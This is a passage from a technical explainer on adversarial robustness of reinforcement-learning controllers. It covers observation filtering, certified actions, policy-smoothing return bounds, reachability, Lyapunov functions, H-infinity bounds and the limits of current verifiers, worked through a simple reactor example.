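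Averaging helped somewhat in LunarLander, but several filters did far more harm than the attacks. On the highway, averaging almost halved the SAC agent's performance, which the attack had not harmed at all. Mohan and colleagues nevertheless write that averaging consistently performs well. Another filter replaces each suspicious reading with the latest one it considered clean. A spacecraft falling fast can easily produce readings that look suspicious, and the policy then steers using an outdated position.

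These tests probably overstate how well the filters work, because the attacks target only the policy. An attacker who knew about the filter could compute perturbations that survive it.

A constant error needs no such computation. If the reactor's controller averages the last three readings and each is one degree too low, the average is also one degree too low, and the temperature still settles 1.34 degrees above the target. Averaging also makes the controller slower to correct real disturbances. A deviation that used to shrink by 59% per step now oscillates and shrinks by only about 14% per step.

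## What can be guaranteed about a policy under perturbation?

Tests show only that a policy withstands the attacks tried so far, while a proof covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented. A proof can show that false readings never change the controller's action, that they never push the return below some bound, or that the plant stays in a safe region despite them.

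One of these can hold without the others. The reactor's optimal policy, $u=-0.794x$, changes its action in response to any false reading, so nobody can prove that its actions stay the same. Yet if no reading is off by more than $\epsilon$, a temperature that starts within $1.34\epsilon$ of the target stays there, because

$$|x_{t+1}|\le 0.406\,|x_t|+0.794\,\epsilon\le 1.34\,\epsilon$$

A bound on the return, in turn, may still allow a brief excursion above a safety limit.

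### Proving that the action stays the same

Suppose a controller chooses between cooling and waiting on the basis of one temperature reading $s$. Its network has two hidden neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1=\max(0,s),\qquad h_2=\max(0,s-1)$$

$$Q(\text{cool})=2h_1,\qquad Q(\text{wait})=h_1+h_2+0.3$$

The reactor is one degree too hot and the attacker can shift the reading by half a degree, so the reading $s$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The controller is certain to cool if cooling's lead, $h_1-h_2-0.3$, is positive throughout that range.

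The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Here $h_1$ is at least 0.5 and $h_2$ is at most 0.5, so the lead is at least −0.3. Because this bound is negative, it does not guarantee that the policy keeps its action. The bound is loose because it combines two values that cannot occur together: $h_1$ is lowest at a reading of 0.5, and $h_2$ is highest at a reading of 1.5.

Linear bounds keep track of this. Between 0.5 and 1.5, $h_1$ equals $s$, and $h_2$ never rises above the line $0.5s-0.25$, which joins its values at the endpoints. The lead is therefore at least $0.5s-0.05$, which is never below 0.2, so the controller cools for every permitted reading. With a budget of 0.8, no proof is possible because a reading of 0.2 makes the controller wait.

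The verifier α,β-CROWN passes such bounds through large networks layer by layer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result is a linear function of the inputs, whose lowest value over the permitted range is easy to compute. If that value is not positive, the verifier splits the range into smaller boxes, where the bounds are tighter, and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

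The controller can also run this check during operation, without access to the true state. If every state within $\epsilon$ of the displayed reading leads to the same action, the true state does too.

An action certification rate is the share of steps in a test run at which the verifier proves that no allowed perturbation can change the action. A rate of 99% over 1,000 steps leaves ten steps unproven, and the timed driving attacks needed only two or three. Once an action has changed, the plant may enter states that the test run never visited, where the other 990 proofs don't apply. A policy with a low rate isn't necessarily weak, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose.

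Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify actions in another way. They average each Q-value over many copies of the reading with random noise added, and the controller acts on these averages, which cannot change abruptly. If the Q-values lie between 0 and 1 and the two best actions have averages $q_1$ and $q_2$, no change to the reading smaller than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

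can alter the action. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With averages of 0.8 and 0.6 and $\sigma=0.1$, the radius $r$ is about 0.029.

This radius limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. If every pixel of an 84-by-84 image changes by the same amount, that square root is 84 times the change per pixel, so a radius of 0.029 allows a uniform change of less than a tenth of the 1/255 per pixel that many Atari attacks use.

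Wu and colleagues compared agents from nine training methods. The largest radii came from RADIAL in Freeway and from a version of the SA penalty in Pong. Both methods train the network to keep its outputs stable. In Pong the radius rose and fell periodically during the game, so some moments were much easier to attack than others.

### Bounding the return of a whole run

Certifying each action separately guarantees the return only if certification succeeds at every step the controller could reach. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) bounds the return directly, so the guarantee can hold even when the perturbation changes some actions. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements matter little while the ball is moving away from it.

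Their controller adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy sees it. The attacker has a total budget $B$ for the whole run, $\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2}\le B$, and may spend it all on a few critical steps. If the noisy controller succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under attack it succeeds with a probability of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

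Success can mean any yes-or-no outcome, such as a return above 400. A controller that succeeds in 99% of runs still succeeds in at least 91% if $B=\sigma$, 63% if $B=2\sigma$ and 25% if $B=3\sigma$. Applying the formula to every possible return threshold gives a bound on the average return.

The same formula was already known for image classifiers, where the proof is simpler. The noisy versions of an image follow a Gaussian distribution, and an attack shifts its center without changing its shape, so the proof only has to compare two Gaussians of the same shape whose centers are a distance $B$ apart.

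In a control problem, the attacker sees how earlier steps turned out and can react. For example, the attacker might raise the second reading if the first noise value was positive and lower it otherwise. Half of the cloud then moves one way and half the other, so the classifier proof no longer works. Kumar and colleagues prove that such reactions cannot push the success probability below the formula's value. The worst attack does the same damage as one that uses the whole budget on one component of the first reading, which only shifts the cloud.

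The proof assumes that the attacker chooses each false reading before the controller draws that step's noise, just as the attacker in the three-state example had to choose before the coin landed. An attacker who can change the data after the noise has been added could cancel the noise, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Kumar and colleagues estimated each bound from 10,000 simulated runs. In a single round of Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the average score guaranteed under any attack within the budget was higher than what undefended agents scored under one actual attack. The bounds did not scale to a full game of Pong.

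Long runs are difficult for smoothing because an attacker who shifts every reading by $\epsilon$ for $T$ steps uses a total budget of $\epsilon\sqrt T$. For the reactor, errors of 0.1 degrees over 100 steps give a budget of one degree. Keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 would require noise of one degree, which by itself makes the temperature fluctuate by about 0.87 degrees, while the attack alone could move it by only 0.134 degrees. Smoothing works for any policy and needs no equations for the plant, but a direct calculation is far better when those equations are available.

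For plants without randomness, Wu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on return that holds in every run. At each state they work out which actions a permitted false reading could trigger, follow all of them, and take the lowest return they find. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps can produce about a million different runs, although pruning and reusing earlier results reduce the work. For a wide range of budgets, the bound equalled the return under an actual attack, so no higher bound was possible. In Pong, however, it was useful only for small budgets.

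### Following every state the plant could reach

A proof about the plant has to combine the policy with the plant's dynamics, for example by computing reachable sets. As *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains, a forward reachable set contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states, and a backward reachable set contains every state from which the system can reach a given target. If no forward set contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers.

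Suppose the reactor starts within one degree of its target and each reading can be off by up to half a degree. The deviation is at most $0.406+0.397\approx0.80$ degrees after one step and 0.72 after two, and the bound then shrinks toward 0.67. The temperature therefore always stays within one degree of its target.

Exact sets are rarely computable for a neural controller, so verifiers compute larger sets that are sure to contain them. These larger sets can grow quickly with each step. If a verifier bounds the reactor's own growth (up to 1.2 degrees) and the controller's adjustment (up to 1.19 degrees) separately and adds them, it gets 2.39 degrees after one step instead of 0.80, because the sum doesn't account for the controller cooling the reactor when it is hot. After a few steps the set is too large to be useful, even though the reactor is safe.

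*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this problem by passing linear bounds through the controller and the plant together. Its verifier, CLIPPER, allows a bounded disturbance at every step, so it covers pushes. But the controller in its model receives the true state, so engineers would have to add false readings as another bounded input to cover them. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that act on uncertain state information.

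### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ gives a guarantee with no time limit. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0,\qquad V(x_{t+1})<V(x_t)\qquad\text{for } x,\,x_t\neq0$$

For the reactor, $V=x^2$ works because each step with true readings multiplies $V$ by about 0.165. But if readings can be off by $\epsilon$, $V$ is certain to fall only while the reactor's deviation from its target exceeds $1.34\epsilon$. The proof that the reactor returns to its target therefore holds only for true readings.

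For a neural controller, researchers usually train a second network to serve as $V$. A verifier then searches for states that violate the conditions, and training continues on those states until the verifier finds none. Checking only sampled states is not enough because violations can lie between them, as narrow errors in a Q-function can.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) speed up the search by dividing the state space into regions where the network for $V$ is linear. Within each region, checking the corners is enough to show that $V$ is positive. They also prove that the general verification problem is co-NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

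Even if $V$ falls everywhere in a verified box, a plant that starts near the edge can leave the box. To rule this out, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, find the lowest value $V$ takes just outside the box. A plant that starts in the box with $V$ below that value cannot leave, because $V$ would have to rise. They also exclude from verification a small area around the target, where $V$ falls too slowly for the solver to confirm the decrease. The proof can then show that the plant gets close to the target, but not that it settles there exactly.

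### Disturbances of limited energy

H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, uses the H-infinity norm to bound the effect of every disturbance of limited energy (the sum of squares over time). For the reactor with accurate readings and pushes $w$, take $V=1.68x^2$. Whatever the temperature and the push,

$$V(x_{t+1})\le V(x_t)-x_t^2+2.84\,w_t^2$$

Adding this up over a run that starts at the target gives

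$$\sum_t x_t^2\le 2.84\sum_t w_t^2$$

because $V$ starts at zero and is never negative. The square root of 2.84 is the reactor's H-infinity norm of 1.68. An H-infinity design chooses the controller that makes this norm as small as possible.

A reading error $e$ acts like a push of $-0.794e$, so the same argument gives $\sum x_t^2\le1.79\sum e_t^2$. Ten readings, each one degree too low, have an energy of 10, so the squared deviations add up to at most 17.9. This bound would allow a single deviation of 4.2 degrees, but the true maximum is 1.34, so an energy bound is a poor way to enforce a temperature limit.

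The norm is routine to calculate for linear plants with linear controllers. For a neural controller, engineers have to verify an inequality like the one above throughout a region of states, much as they would for a Lyapunov function. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does something related for nonlinear plants, with disturbances whose permitted size depends on the state.

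### How large a system can anyone verify?

The table shows results from Yarbrough and colleagues, who used a 64-core processor. The times include training the Lyapunov function.

| System | State variables | Neural controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 neurons | 11 s |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | 4 layers of 64 neurons | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic spreading through a network | 10 | None | 77 s |

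The ten-variable system was much quicker to verify than the four-variable arm, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. The arm has complicated dynamics and a larger neural network in the loop. Checking a finished Lyapunov function for the arm took 143 seconds, while two leading general-purpose verifiers failed to finish within an hour. The proof covers joint angles up to 22.5 degrees from the resting position.

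Akinwande and colleagues compared six verifiers based on reachable sets on standard benchmarks from a 2025 competition.

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Navigation | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 s | 61 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Failed | All failed |

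The airplane's specification is false, so the verifiers only computed the reachable sets and did not prove safety. The largest systems that any of them proved safe had six state variables. Simulated robots in the attack literature have far more, with 111 for Ant.

Bounding a network on its own is easier than bounding it together with the plant. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports computing output bounds for networks with 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons in about 378 seconds. Such bounds are enough to certify actions, but predicting where the plant will go also requires the plant's dynamics.

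Faster computers help only to a limited extent because the work of verification grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Dividing the range of each variable into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes for four variables and a trillion for twelve. Verifiers avoid splitting where the bounds are already good enough, but the growth is still rapid.

### When an assumption fails

| Guarantee | Assumption about the attacker | Assumption about the plant |
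|---|---|---|
| Unchanged action | Stays within a budget at each step | None |
| Return bound from smoothing | Has a total budget and cannot react to the current noise | Behaves as in the test runs |
| Reachable sets | Keeps every false reading and push within known bounds | Follows the model |
| Lyapunov function | Usually absent, or limited to bounded pushes | Follows the model |
| H-infinity bound | Has limited energy | Is linear, with equipment that never reaches its limits |

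The effect of an error in the plant model depends on how much margin the controller has. If the reactor's deviations grow by 25% per step instead of the modeled 20%, the temperature shift caused by a constant false reading rises modestly, from 1.34 to 1.46 times the error in the reading. If they grow by 80%, the same controller cannot stabilize the reactor. In Doyle's plant, an error of slightly more than 1% in the loop's gain was enough to destabilize the loop.

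Verifiers often need a simplified model of the controlled system. In one benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a small neural network replaces the equations of a quadrotor. A proof about that network applies to the quadrotor only if it also accounts for the difference between the network and the quadrotor. Akinwande and colleagues likewise replace continuous motion with discrete time steps, so their proofs apply to the discrete-time version.

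An attacker who exceeds the budget can cause a sudden failure. For example, if a reactor starts at its target and its equipment is limited to half a degree per step, it provably never runs away when its readings are off by at most 1.8 degrees, but a constant error of 1.9 degrees makes it run away. The controller cannot confirm that the attacker is staying within the budget unless it has a sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

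A guarantee can also fail to apply to an attack because it covers the wrong inputs or the wrong kind of change. For example, a proof that allows for false thermometer readings does not cover altered cooling commands. Likewise, proving that no change of 1/255 per pixel can affect a car's action does not rule out an attack that removes a pedestrian from the image.
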